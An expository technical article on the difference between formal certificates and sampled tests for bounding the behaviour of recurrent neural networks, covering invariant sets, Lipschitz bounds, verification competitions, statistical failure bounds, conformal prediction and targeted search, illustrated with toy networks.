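# Proving and testing bounds on recurrent neural networks: what certificates and sampled tests each guarantee

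## Recurrent networks and the claims made about them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next as memory. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition, translation, forecasting and control, where the right output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. Because each hidden state depends on the previous one, a small error or disturbance at one step can fade, persist or grow over the following steps.

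There are two ways to bound what a recurrent network can do. A certificate is a proof, usually computed, that a bound holds for every input and every starting state in a stated set. A sampled test runs the network on inputs that the tester draws at random or chooses by a search.

### One update, repeated

Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, write the update of a standard recurrent network as

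h_t = φ(W_h h_(t−1) + W_x x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_(t−1) is the previous hidden state, W_h and W_x are matrices of learned weights, and b is a learned offset. The activation function φ acts on each entry separately. Common choices are tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU, which is max(0, z). The output of tanh stays between −1 and 1, which is a range bound. The slopes of tanh and ReLU stay between 0 and 1, which is a slope bound. An output layer, usually linear, turns h_t into the output y_t, at every step or only at the last.

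*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives a toy example of a network with one input, one memory value and ReLU activation, in which every weight is 1. The state starts at 0 and updates as h_t = max(0, h_(t−1) + x_t), so the network keeps a running total of its inputs that cannot fall below zero. The output equals the state, so the inputs 0.5, 1.5, −1 and −3 produce the outputs 0.5, 2, 1 and 0.

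The horizon of a claim is the number of time steps it covers, finite or unlimited. The standard technique for a finite horizon of T steps is unrolling, which copies the network T times and feeds the state of each copy into the next. The result is a feed-forward network, one without loops, that takes the whole sequence as a single input. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, proved that an unrolled ReLU network gives the same output as the original on every sequence of length T. A proof about the unrolled network therefore also applies to the recurrent one, but only for T steps.

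Gated networks, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM), extend the basic network by multiplying parts of the update by gates, which are learned factors between 0 and 1 that set how much old state is kept and how much new input enters. State-space models, another relative of the basic network, update their state by a linear rule. In selective versions such as Mamba, the coefficients of that rule depend on the input.

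Both kinds now appear mostly in hybrids with the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, cited in *The Key Handoff* (2026), is a family of hybrid Mamba-Transformer language models. The hybrids in *CHASE* (2026) use Mamba-2 in most layers and attention in a few. *MamTra* (2026) applies a similar mixture to speech synthesis, and *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) is about hybrids built on xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM.

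### What people want bounded

Every claim about a recurrent network assumes a set X of inputs that may arrive at each step and a set H_0 of states in which the network may start. A bound proved for inputs between −3 and 3 no longer applies once an input of 4 arrives.

The simplest claim is that no entry of the hidden state exceeds some number B in size. A safety claim is that the network, or the system it controls, never enters a specified unsafe region. Akintunde and colleagues study the case where the network controls an agent in a closed loop. The network chooses an action, the action changes the environment, and the network's next input is an observation of the changed environment. In one of their example specifications, a cart on a track of length 100 must be within 10 of the start after five time steps.

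Both claims are about the reachable set, the set of all states the network can be in at a given step, over all allowed inputs and starting states. For the toy network with inputs between −3 and 3, the reachable set at step t is the interval from 0 to 3t. The reachable sets of larger networks have very complicated shapes, so verifiers usually work with an over-approximation, a simpler set, such as a box, that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If the over-approximation doesn't overlap the unsafe region, neither does the reachable set.

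An invariant set is a set of states that no allowed input can make the network leave. If it contains all the starting states, it contains every state the network will ever reach. The toy network has no bounded invariant set, because when the state is at any proposed upper limit, an input of 3 pushes it past that limit.

A third kind of claim concerns decisions. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, so an image classifier cannot be proved fully correct. Robustness is easier to state. It means that small changes to the input do not change the classification. For a recurrent classifier, these changes may affect every element of the sequence. The margin is the score of the original class minus the highest score of any other class, and the decision is safe as long as the margin stays positive for all allowed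 changes.

Where the output is a number rather than a class, the natural question is how far it can move. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which a change of input can be magnified in the output, that is, the smallest L for which

‖f(v) − f(v′)‖ ≤ L ‖v − v′‖

holds for every pair of inputs v and v′. Hamelbeck and Schiffer let v stand for the whole input sequence together with the starting state h_0. They include h_0 because some controllers restart their model so often that an error in the starting state never has time to die away. For the toy network this constant is easy to work out. While the state stays positive, the output after T steps is simply h_0 plus the sum of the inputs, so the constant is √(T+1), about 2.4 at five steps and 10 at a hundred. No single step magnifies anything, yet the sensitivity to the sequence as a whole has no limit as the horizon grows.

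The last group of claims is about memory. Contraction is the property that two runs with the same inputs approach each other at a guaranteed rate, whatever states they started from:

‖h_t − h′_t‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖h_0 − h′_0‖, with C fixed and ρ below 1

In a contracting network, the effect of the starting state fades over time, and so does the effect of any error in it. Engineers often want this in a controller or a predictor. But a network that has to retain a word from the start of a paragraph needs nearly the opposite, a guarantee that runs with different beginnings stay distinguishable. The toy network does not contract. If one run starts at 1 and another at 2, and every input is zero, the two runs stay exactly 1 apart. A single input of −3 would erase the difference, so whether the starting state keeps affecting this network depends on the inputs.

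### The worst case, from below and from above

These claims share a form. Pick the quantity g that should stay small, such as the largest output during a run, or the margin with its sign reversed. The worst case over a horizon of T steps is

M_T = max g(h_0, x_1, …, x_T), over all h_0 in H_0 and all x_1, …, x_T in X

and the claim is that M_T stays below some threshold c. (For forgetting or sensitivity, which compare two runs, the maximum is over pairs. For an unlimited horizon one takes the least upper bound over all T.) Nobody can usually compute M_T exactly, but one can close in on it from two sides. Any single run gives a value of g that the maximum must at least equal, so a sampled test yields a lower bound. A sound certificate yields a number U that no run exceeds, which is an upper bound:

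g(any one run) ≤ M_T ≤ U

Jacoby and colleagues ask whether the toy network's output can reach 16 within five steps when each input lies between −3 and 3. The output at step t cannot exceed the sum of the positive inputs so far, which is at most 3t. The upper bound U over five steps is therefore 15, so the output cannot reach 16. The bound is exact here because five inputs of 3 produce 15.

The claim "the output stays below 14" is also false, for the same reason. But a tester who draws each input uniformly from the allowed range will see an output of 14 or more in only one run out of 933,120, because all five inputs have to be close to 3 at once. A test of a thousand random runs would therefore almost certainly pass. A passed test shows only that the lower bound on the maximum obtained by sampling is under the threshold, and the maximum itself may be well above it. A single run that reaches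 14, however, disproves the claim.

A targeted search looks for the worst input by optimisation, usually gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges the inputs in the direction that raises g fastest. On the toy network, starting from a run whose state stays positive, it would go directly to five inputs of 3. The search raises the lower bound, often by a lot, but the result is still a lower bound.

A failed proof does not show that a claim is false, because the verifier's bounds may be too loose. Suppose a verifier has shown only that the toy network's memory before step t is at most 4(t−1). This is true, since the real limit is 3(t−1). At step five, the looser bound allows a memory value of 16 and hence an output of 19, so the verifier cannot rule out an output of 16. It may even return a state that produces this output, although no run of the network reaches that state. Jacoby and colleagues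 deliberately build such an over-approximating query to avoid unrolling, and they note that a violation found in it may be an artefact of coarse bounds. The failure establishes only that U is above the threshold, and M_T may lie on either side of it. Settling the claim requires a tighter bound or an actual run that violates it.

The certification gap is the ratio of a certified upper bound to the largest value that a search has found. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained recurrent networks to predict levels in a simulated system of tanks, certified an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, and compared it with the largest values found by random sampling and an active search. The certified bound was about 1% above the largest value found on short sequences and about 30% above it on longer ones. The true constant lies between the two values, and the ratio alone does not show whether the proof was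 too loose or the search too weak.

### Three verdicts

A verifier can return one of three verdicts on a claim: proved, refuted or unknown. Most tools search for an allowed input that breaks the property, so "unsatisfiable" means the claim is proved and "satisfiable" means it is refuted. Ideally, the tool also returns the input that breaks the property. "Unknown" covers everything else, including a timeout.

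A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question in its class. Neither property is worth much alone. For example, a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound but proves nothing.

The scoring rules of the yearly neural network verification competition show how seriously the field takes incorrect results. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an unknown earned none, and an incorrect result lost 150. Nobody knows the true answer to most of the instances, so a tool that claims a violation has to supply an input, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

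One entrant, SobolBox, evaluates the network at well-spread sample points, refines the most extreme outputs by optimisation, and declares a property proved if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. This range is only a lower bound on the true range, whereas a proof needs an upper bound. The tool's own description calls these verdicts "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 questions about image-generating networks, SobolBox had 19 answers accepted and 2 penalised, for a score of −110 points. The two leading tools each answered 20 questions without a penalty.

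Results from the same competition give some idea of how much an incomplete verifier misses. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then makes one attempt at a proof that takes little compute. On the main track it refuted 1,007 properties and proved 544, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, refuted 1,182 and proved 1,982. The basic search came close to the winner on refutations, but most of the proofs needed more elaborate methods. These figures are only a rough guide to recurrent networks, because none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe contains one, although α,β-CROWN and two other entrants support them.

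Proving that a verification method is sound also doesn't guarantee that the program implementing it is sound. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample, and *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that the solvers used by complete methods may include heuristics that break soundness.

### What recurrence adds

Unrolling turns a recurrent network into an ordinary one, but recurrent networks still need separate treatment, partly because the unrolled network can be very large. Jacoby and colleagues count (t−1)·n additional nodes for a network with n memory units over t steps, and sequences in real applications can run to hundreds of steps. Verifying a feed-forward ReLU network is NP-complete, with a worst-case running time exponential in the number of neurons. The input space also grows with the number of steps. Ten sensor readings per step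 over a hundred steps make an input of 1,000 dimensions, and both a proof and a search must account for all of them.

Errors also compound. In a feed-forward network, each layer has its own weights, and one layer may shrink what another has stretched. A recurrent network applies the same weights at every step, so a direction that W_h stretches can be stretched repeatedly. In a single linear memory, h_t = a·h_(t−1) + x_t, an error in the starting state shrinks to about 0.5% of its size after fifty steps if a is 0.9, and grows 117-fold if a is 1.1. Hamelbeck and Schiffer observe that when disturbances grow like this, the Lipschitz constant tends to infinity as the horizon grows, and no bound independent of the horizon exists.

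The verifier's own imprecision compounds in the same way. A verifier replaces each activation function with simpler bounds, and the slack this introduces accumulates as it passes through the recurrent connections. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) identifies this as the main difficulty. In the linear example, a slack of ε added at every step grows after fifty steps to about 10ε if a is 0.9, 50ε if a is 1, and over 1,100ε if a is 1.1. A certificate can therefore become useless on a long sequence even when the bounds at each step are nearly exact.

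Because a recurrent network applies the same update at every step, a fact about a single step can hold for all of them. To show that a set of states is invariant, it is enough to check that one update from any state in the set leads to another state in the set. The size of this check does not depend on the length of the sequence.

This matters most when a run has no fixed end. A controller may run for as long as the machine is switched on, so Bollig also defines recurrent networks over infinite sequences. Typical requirements for such systems involve timing, such as requiring that a variable soon drops back whenever it crosses a critical threshold. Unrolling cannot prove claims of this kind. The procedure of Akintunde and colleagues is sound and complete, but only for a bounded number of steps.

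For unlimited horizons, no such procedure can exist in general. Bollig proves this for networks that have ReLU in the hidden layer and a sigmoid at the output and take inputs from a finite alphabet. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every such network, whether there is an input string, of any length, that brings the output to at least ½. This follows because these networks can simulate every probabilistic finite automaton, a machine that moves among finitely many states with probabilities that depend on the letter it reads, and the corresponding question about those automata is undecidable. A sound verifier may still find an invariant set for an individual network, but on some networks it will have to answer "unknown" or run forever.

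## What sampled tests can establish

### One stored bit

A single neuron is enough to show how far a sampled test can fall short of a proof. Its update is

h_t = tanh(2h_(t−1) + u_t)

With no input, the state settles at about 0.9575 if it started positive and about −0.9575 if it started negative, so the neuron stores one bit as the sign of h. (The example and its arithmetic are not from a publication.) Suppose the state starts at 0.9575 and a disturbance u_t of size at most r arrives at every step. Can the disturbances flip the bit?

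For small r, an invariant set rules it out. Take an interval [a, 1]. The state cannot leave it at the top, because tanh never exceeds 1. The update increases with both h and u, so the lowest next state comes from h = a and u = −r, and the interval is invariant if tanh(2a − r) ≥ a. Applying the inverse function artanh to both sides turns the condition into

r ≤ 2a − artanh(a)

The right-hand side is largest at a = 1/√2 ≈ 0.707, where its derivative, 2 − 1/(1 − a²), is zero. Its value there is 1.4142 − 0.8814 = 0.5328. So for disturbances up to about 0.533, the interval [0.707, 1] is invariant and the bit is never lost.

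At r = 0.6 no such interval exists, and it takes twelve inputs of −0.6 in a row to flip the bit. A tester might draw each of the twelve inputs independently and uniformly between −0.6 and 0.6. Because the update is increasing, a given input can be largest, with the bit still flipping, when the other eleven are all −0.6. Working backwards from h_12 = 0 in that case gives the threshold that each input must stay below for the bit to flip.

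| Step | State if every input so far is −0.6 | Threshold for this input | Chance of a draw below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | −0.371 | 19.1% |
| 2 | 0.811 | −0.505 | 7.9% |
| 3 | 0.771 | −0.540 | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.736 | −0.554 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 0.703 | −0.559 | 3.4% |
| 6 | 0.667 | −0.560 | 3.4% |
| 7 | 0.625 | −0.556 | 3.6% |
| 8 | 0.572 | −0.548 | 4.3% |
| 9 | 0.496 | −0.532 | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.373 | −0.502 | 8.2% |
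| 11 | 0.146 | −0.437 | 13.6% |
| 12 | −0.299 | −0.291 | 25.7% |

A flip within twelve steps requires all twelve draws to fall below their thresholds, and the product of the last column is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. The true chance is lower, because an input near its threshold leaves no slack for the others. A billion random runs would have less than one chance in 100,000 of containing a flip. The tester would therefore almost certainly see no flips at r = 0.6, even though twelve inputs can flip the bit there, and could not distinguish this case from r = 0.53, where the bit can never flip.

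### Runs without a failure

A test with no failures still gives a statistical upper bound on the failure probability. If each run fails independently with probability p, all N runs pass with probability (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, since ln 20 ≈ 3. After N runs without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/N, or 0.3% for a thousand runs.

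Cutting the chance of a wrong bound from 5% to one in a billion only raises the 3 to about 21, so a tester needs about seven times as many runs. Bounding a very small probability takes far more. To bound the neuron's flip probability at 10⁻¹⁴, a tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs, even with a 5% chance of a wrong bound.

If some runs fail, the same reasoning works with the binomial distribution. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) calls this the holdout method. After a reachable set has been estimated from one batch of runs, the tester draws a fresh batch, counts how many runs end outside the set, and converts the count into an upper bound on the probability of landing outside. In the paper's test on the Duffing oscillator, a standard chaotic system, the allowed chance of error was one in a billion, and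 the average bound was 2.26% with 1,500 fresh runs and 0.73% with 15,000.

All of this applies only to the distribution the tester drew from, including how the inputs at different steps depend on each other. If a faulty sensor adds one random offset to the neuron's input and holds it for the whole run, each input is still uniform between −0.6 and 0.6. But any offset below about −0.595 flips the bit within twelve steps, which happens in about 0.4% of runs. Over long enough runs, every offset below −0.533 flips it, and the figure rises to 5.6%. A bound of 10⁻¹⁴ for independent noise therefore doesn't apply to a sensor that drifts.

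### Hoeffding bounds

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an average rather than a count of failures. If N independent outcomes all lie between 0 and 1, their average differs from the true mean by more than ε with probability at most

2·exp(−2Nε²)

Hoeffding's inequality applies to pass-or-fail results, prediction errors, and any other quantity with known limits. Using it to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs. The inequality assumes that the runs are independent, that outcomes always stay within the limits, and that the tester fixed the number of runs before seeing results. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which makes it loose for rare events. After a thousand runs without a failure, the one-sided version bounds the failure rate at 3.9%, thirteen times the 0.3% given by the 3/N rule.

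Where the runs come from matters as much as how many there are. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study recurrent networks trained by trial and error to control an agent that observes only part of its surroundings. They fix the current observation and ask what share of the possible hidden states would lead to an undesired action. Drawing hidden states uniformly from a box gives a misleading answer, because most points in the box are states the agent could never reach. Over-approximations have the same weakness.

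RNN-ProVe trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that the policy can produce, then estimates what share of the states accepted by the classifier violate the property being tested. The method is meant to guarantee, with confidence 1 − δ, that the estimate is within ε of the true share. Computing the share exactly is #P-hard, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it.

Marzari and Marchesini argue that a share is more informative than a verdict of safe or unsafe, since two policies that both fail may fail at very different rates. Their argument holds for comparing policies, but a share is weaker as a safety claim. The classifier learns from the histories that occurred in training, so the share may leave out a hidden state that only an unusual history produces.

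### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses sampled runs to compute a set that a new run will probably stay inside. The tester gives each of m calibration runs a score, such as the largest distance during the run between a model's predicted state and the actual state. The set contains every run that scores at or below a threshold, which is the ℓ-th smallest calibration score, where ℓ is (m + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. With 99 calibration runs and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. A new run from the same distribution is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its score is at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) sets out this rule and applies it to image-segmentation networks.

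The method treats the network as a black box and needs no bound on its weights or slopes, but the calibration runs and the new run must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Runs drawn independently from one distribution are exchangeable, but successive stretches of a single long run generally aren't, because each begins where the last one ended.

The 90% guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the tester might have drawn. The coverage from one particular set varies, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points in the example of 99 runs. Hashemi and colleagues therefore state two probabilities: the coverage, and the confidence that the calibration set achieves it. Guaranteeing the second can take many runs. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error, Dietrich and colleagues needed 1,047 runs to keep the coverage within five points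 of 95%, and 72,347 runs to keep it within half a point.

The holdout method did slightly better in the comparison, with 2.26% against 2.80% for conformal prediction at 1,500 runs. Conformal prediction requires choosing the error rate before seeing the data, so using the observed number of failures requires an extra correction. However, it can repair a poor set by enlarging it, while the holdout method only evaluates a given set.

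Long runs can also require more calibration data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) applies the method to a model of a system's dynamics and bounds the prediction error separately at each of K steps. Prediction errors at different steps can be correlated in any way, so the simplest bound on the failure rate for the whole run is the sum of the failure rates allowed at each step. To keep the total at 5% over fifty steps, each step is allowed 0.1%, and the conformal rule then needs at least 999 calibration runs to give a finite threshold. The paper also considers a time-series bound that uses the data more efficiently.

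### Sampled estimates inside a verifier

Some tools combine sampling with proof. A verifier can replace an activation function with simpler bounds, which are tighter when the function's inputs span a narrower range. Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, estimate these ranges from random samples instead of computing ranges guaranteed to contain every possible value. On feed-forward image classifiers, they certified input changes up to 3.62 times as large as worst-case methods could, at a stated confidence of at least 99%.

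The estimate is based on a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of further outputs will exceed the largest of 59 random outputs. Marzari and colleagues point out that this result does not limit how far those outputs exceed it. They also use extreme value theory, which extrapolates from the largest samples to the maximum, to bound the size of the excess.

The one-bit neuron shows what can go wrong. Random runs at r = 0.6 would suggest that its state is always positive, and a verifier that used this range would certify the bit as safe. Such a verifier is not sound in the strict sense, and some of the extra robustness it certifies may not exist.

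*Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, a 2025 technical report, describes how to query a neural sequence classifier as a black box, learn a compact automaton that imitates it, and check the automaton's robustness exactly. If the check fails on some input and the network's answer changes there too, the network is definitely not robust. A successful check gives only a statistical guarantee for the network, because the automaton and the network may disagree on unsampled inputs.

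### Adversaries and shifted inputs

A failure probability describes how often failures occur when inputs are drawn from the tested distribution. But an adversary who controls the neuron's input can choose inputs that flip the bit in twelve steps every time, however unlikely those twelve inputs are under random noise.

The survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) advises readers to check where the distribution came from. Some problems specify it, as when noise has a known source. In others, the tester makes it up, for instance by sampling uniformly over the allowed set. The percentage from a uniform test is a share of that set's volume, which may be unrelated to how often anything happens in use.

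Small probabilities can also hide large distances. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study systems without inputs, in which only the starting state is uncertain. An estimated reachable set can miss almost no probability and still leave out a thin region far from everything it contains, and that region may be the unsafe one. They ask how many samples an estimate needs before it matches the true set to within a distance r everywhere. In the worst case the number grows like

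(e^(LT) / r)^n

where n is the dimension of the state, T the horizon and L the fastest rate at which the dynamics can separate neighbouring states. They also prove that no method based on independent samples can avoid this growth. For a ten-dimensional state with LT = 1, an accuracy of a tenth of the starting set's radius and 95% confidence, their lower bound comes to about 250 billion samples. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 22,000.

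That applies to the hardest systems in their class, and real ones may be easier. In their experiments with a simulated robot arm, the fitted trend implies that halving the error takes about 12 times as many samples when the state has four dimensions and about 65 times as many when it has eight. Steering the samples towards informative places reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but they still rose with the dimension. The proofs don't extend directly to a recurrent network that receives a new input at every step. Liu and colleagues note that with inputs, important regions may get very little probability, depending on how the tester samples the inputs.

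The distribution can shift without an adversary. In *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect of such a shift on a learned world model, a network that predicts what a robot arm's camera will see after a given movement. They took 192 recorded movements and computed conformal sets with a nominal coverage of 90%. Then they changed how often large and small movements occurred, while keeping the model and the physics the same. Larger movements tended to have larger prediction errors. Under the strongest shift, the 90% sets covered 55.0% of outcomes.

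If the tester knows how the distribution has changed, they can restore part of the lost coverage by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the new conditions. Coverage rose to 91.0% with weights based on the true ratio of new to old probabilities, and to 90.9% with a ratio learned from unlabelled data. However, weighting reduced the effective number of calibration runs from 500 to 73. The method assumes that each situation still leads to the same outcomes as before and that every situation in the new distribution could already occur in the old one. These results are also for single-step predictions, whereas over many steps the distribution of a recurrent network's own states shifts as well.

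### Searching for the worst input

A targeted search looks for the worst behaviour that an allowed input can cause, instead of estimating how often bad behaviour occurs. The tester first chooses a loss, a single number that grows as the behaviour gets worse. For the neuron, this can be −h_12, which is positive exactly when the bit has flipped. The search then starts from an allowed input sequence, runs the network forward and stores every state.

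Next comes the gradient through time. The chain rule, applied from the last step back to the first, shows how much each input influenced the loss. For the neuron, the influence of the input at step t on the final state is

∂h_12/∂u_t = (1 − h_t²) · 2(1 − h_(t+1)²) · … · 2(1 − h_12²)

The search repeatedly moves every input a little in the direction that raises the loss and pulls back any input that has left the allowed range. Since the loss of a larger network usually has many local peaks, the tester restarts from other sequences and keeps the run with the highest loss.

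The formula also shows how a search can fail. Near the resting state, each factor 2(1 − h²) is about 0.166, so the first of the twelve inputs has 370 million times less influence than the last. A search that moves inputs in proportion to the gradient may stop long before the early ones have changed. A common variant uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so it pushes all twelve inputs towards −0.6 at the same rate and finds the flip at once.

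At r = 0.53 the same search ends with every input at −0.53 and the bit intact, as the state sinks towards 0.74. By itself, this result shows only that the search found nothing worse. It is the true worst case for this neuron, but that follows from the update formula, which is increasing in h and u, and not from the search. A general recurrent network has weights of both signs, so this argument does not apply and the searched value remains a lower bound, as it did in Hamelbeck and Schiffer's search on their tank-level networks.

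In *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much larger an error a search can find than random testing does. Their network is a neural operator, which learns to solve differential equations, rather than a recurrent network. It has four layers that run on a simulated optical processor. The processor has 32 settings that manufacturing can control only to within a tolerance, and the question is how large the error can become within those tolerances.

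In all 120 trained models, the search found a device whose error was 1.06 to 2.71 times the largest error among 1,000 random devices. The search used 16,256 evaluations rather than 1,000, but on 24 models where random sampling got the same budget, the factor was still 1.21 to 2.26. None of the 1,000 random devices reached the error found by the search, so the upper confidence limit on the probability of drawing such a device is 0.37% for each model (3.7/N rather than 3/N, because the interval is two-sided). As Roy and colleagues note, this limit doesn't measure how large the error is.

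They also tried to extrapolate from random samples to the extreme errors, but for two of the four tasks the fitted tail ended below an error that the search had reached. This is a reason not to rely on extreme value theory to estimate errors that sampling missed. Random corners, in which every setting sits at one end of its tolerance, came within 10% of the searched error in 8 of 24 models. Corners work very well on the one-bit neuron, where a flip occurs in one run out of 4,096 if each input is either −0.6 or 0.6 with equal chance. They work there only because the worst input happens to lie at a corner, which a tester of a larger network can't know in advance.

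### Coverage-guided testing

Around 2018, researchers tried to measure how thoroughly recurrent networks had been tested by adapting coverage, a software engineering measure of which parts of a program the tests have exercised. *DeepCruiser* (2018) groups a network's hidden states into a finite number of abstract states and counts how many of these states, and of the transitions between them, a set of test sequences visits. *testRNN* (2019) also adapts coverage to recurrent networks. *RNN-Test* (2019) combines coverage with a search for adversarial inputs, and reports that coverage of the hidden state guided the search better than coverage of single neurons.

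These measures help a tester spread effort and find more varied failures, but they don't establish any bounds. If a tester divides the neuron's states into positive and negative, random tests will cover both but miss the transition between them. The coverage score is the same at r = 0.53, where that transition is impossible, and at r = 0.6, where it is possible but hard to find.

### What a recurrent state can forget

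When the disturbance stops, the neuron's state drifts back to 0.9575 from anywhere between 0.707 and 1. This corrects the error without losing information, because only the state's sign carries any. *What Can a Recurrent State Safely Forget?* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) turns this observation into a general rule and a testing procedure.

Two hidden states are equivalent if every possible future experiment has the same expected outcome from both. A correction that moves the hidden state is harmless when the new state is equivalent to the old one. If k of the hidden state's d dimensions affect future outcomes, an exact correction can remove errors in at most d − k independent directions. A memory with finitely many values can also have a safe zone around each value, as the one-bit neuron does. In a memory that stores a continuous quantity, every small displacement produces another valid value, so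 no correction can recover the original exactly.

Their simulations show both cases. When they added noise to a memory with eight discrete states, snapping to the nearest state at each step reduced the state error from 0.670 to 0.187. For a continuous memory, a correction that removed only irrelevant noise left an error of 0.108 in the stored value, while one that shrank the whole state raised the error to 0.574.

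A tester can't run every future experiment, so the certificate works with a fixed list, called the audit bank, and a shorter list for everyday use. What it certifies is a margin: any two states that differ by at least δ on some audit test also differ by at least Ω on some test in the short list. If a correction changes the short list's predictions by at most ξ, and those predictions are accurate to within τ, then

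ξ + 2τ < Ω

guarantees that the correction changes no expected audit outcome by δ or more.

To estimate Ω, the tester chooses a grid of anchor states, resets a simulator to each one, runs every audit test many times with random inputs, and averages the results. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of each average. The certified margin is the smallest measured margin minus an allowance for this error and another for the distance between anchors.

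Zhang and Xu applied the procedure to a simulated pendulum balanced by random control forces, with 75 anchors and nine audit tests of whether the pole is still upright after a given time. They collected 500 outcomes for each pair of anchor and test, 337,500 in total, and chose δ = 0.80. The certified margin was 0.396, with a 5% chance of error. Prediction errors were at most 0.141 for a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM), 0.147 for an LSTM and 0.168 for a selective state-space model. Twice the largest error is 0.336, which is below the margin, so all three networks passed. Collecting the outcomes took under a minute on a workstation.

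This guarantee is stronger than the usual statistical kind in that it covers every state in the declared region, not just most of them. The grid extends the result from the anchors to the states in between, and randomness enters only through the estimated averages. But the extension depends on the grid being fine enough, which the theorem assumes. The guarantee also applies only to the chosen list of tests, and because it concerns expected outcomes under random forces, it doesn't cover an adversary who picks the forces. A δ of 0.80 is coarse on a scale from 0 to 1, since a correction could change the probability of the pole staying upright by 0.7 and still be within the certified limit.

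Finer margins quickly become impractical to test because the number of outcomes required grows like Ω^−(k+2). Zhang and Xu prove that no method can improve this exponent without further assumptions. For k = 4 and a margin of 0.25, their schedule already requires more than ten billion outcomes.

When nobody can reset the system to a chosen state, only an empirical audit on held-out data is possible. Zhang and Xu carried out two, one of which used motion-sensor recordings of people walking, sitting or lying down, with different people in the training and test sets. They added noise to the hidden states of a GRU, an LSTM and a state-space model and then applied their correction, which changed the six activity outputs by about 10⁻¹⁵. Shrinking the whole state instead changed each output by at least 0.107. The correction's effect seems to be this small mostly by design, since it only shrinks directions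 that the outputs don't depend on.

The second audit is more informative because it measures errors on a task. A recurrent network received handwritten digits one pixel at a time over 64 steps, with noise added to its state at each step. It misclassified 10.1% of them with the selective correction and 86.3% with uniform shrinking. A separate network with a contracting design misclassified 12.1%, so the selective correction had only a small advantage over a sensible alternative.

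Zhang and Xu don't call either audit a certificate, and they prove that recordings alone can't provide one. Suppose the recorded runs never enter some region of states. Two systems that differ only inside that region would produce the same recordings, so no calculation on the recordings can determine which of the two the network is running in.

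## What bounded activation functions contribute to a proof

The update equation covers every state, unlike recorded runs. Much of what a proof uses from the equation comes from the activation function, whose shape does not depend on the weights.

### Range, slope and straight pieces

Besides the range bound and the slope bound, piecewise linearity is a third property of an activation function that matters in proofs. A piecewise-linear function consists of finitely many straight pieces. A function can have one of these three properties without the others.

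| Function | Output | Slope | Straight pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | none |
| Sigmoid | 0 to 1 | 0 to ¼ | none |
| Hard-tanh (clips its input to the range −1 to 1) | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 3 |
| ReLU | 0 upwards, no limit | 0 to 1 | 2 |

Different proof techniques use different columns of this table. The range bound confines the state to a box. The slope bound limits how far two runs can move apart in one step, so proofs about Lipschitz constants and contraction rely on it. The basic certificate of Hamelbeck and Schiffer uses only the activation function's slope limits. Exact solvers need the function to be piecewise linear, because they split the network into cases that are each linear. Of the functions in the table, only hard-tanh has all three properties.

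### The free box

In a tanh network, every entry of the hidden state lies between −1 and 1 after a single update, whatever the weights, inputs and starting state. The box [−1, 1]^n is therefore an invariant set, and finding it requires no computation. For sigmoid units, the box is [0, 1]^n.

If the inputs are bounded too, the box also limits each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum that enters the activation function. Let w_ij be the recurrent weights of neuron i, v_ik its input weights, b_i its bias, and M the largest size of any input entry. Once the state is in the box, the pre-activation z_i satisfies

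|z_i − b_i| ≤ Σ_j |w_ij| + M Σ_k |v_ik|

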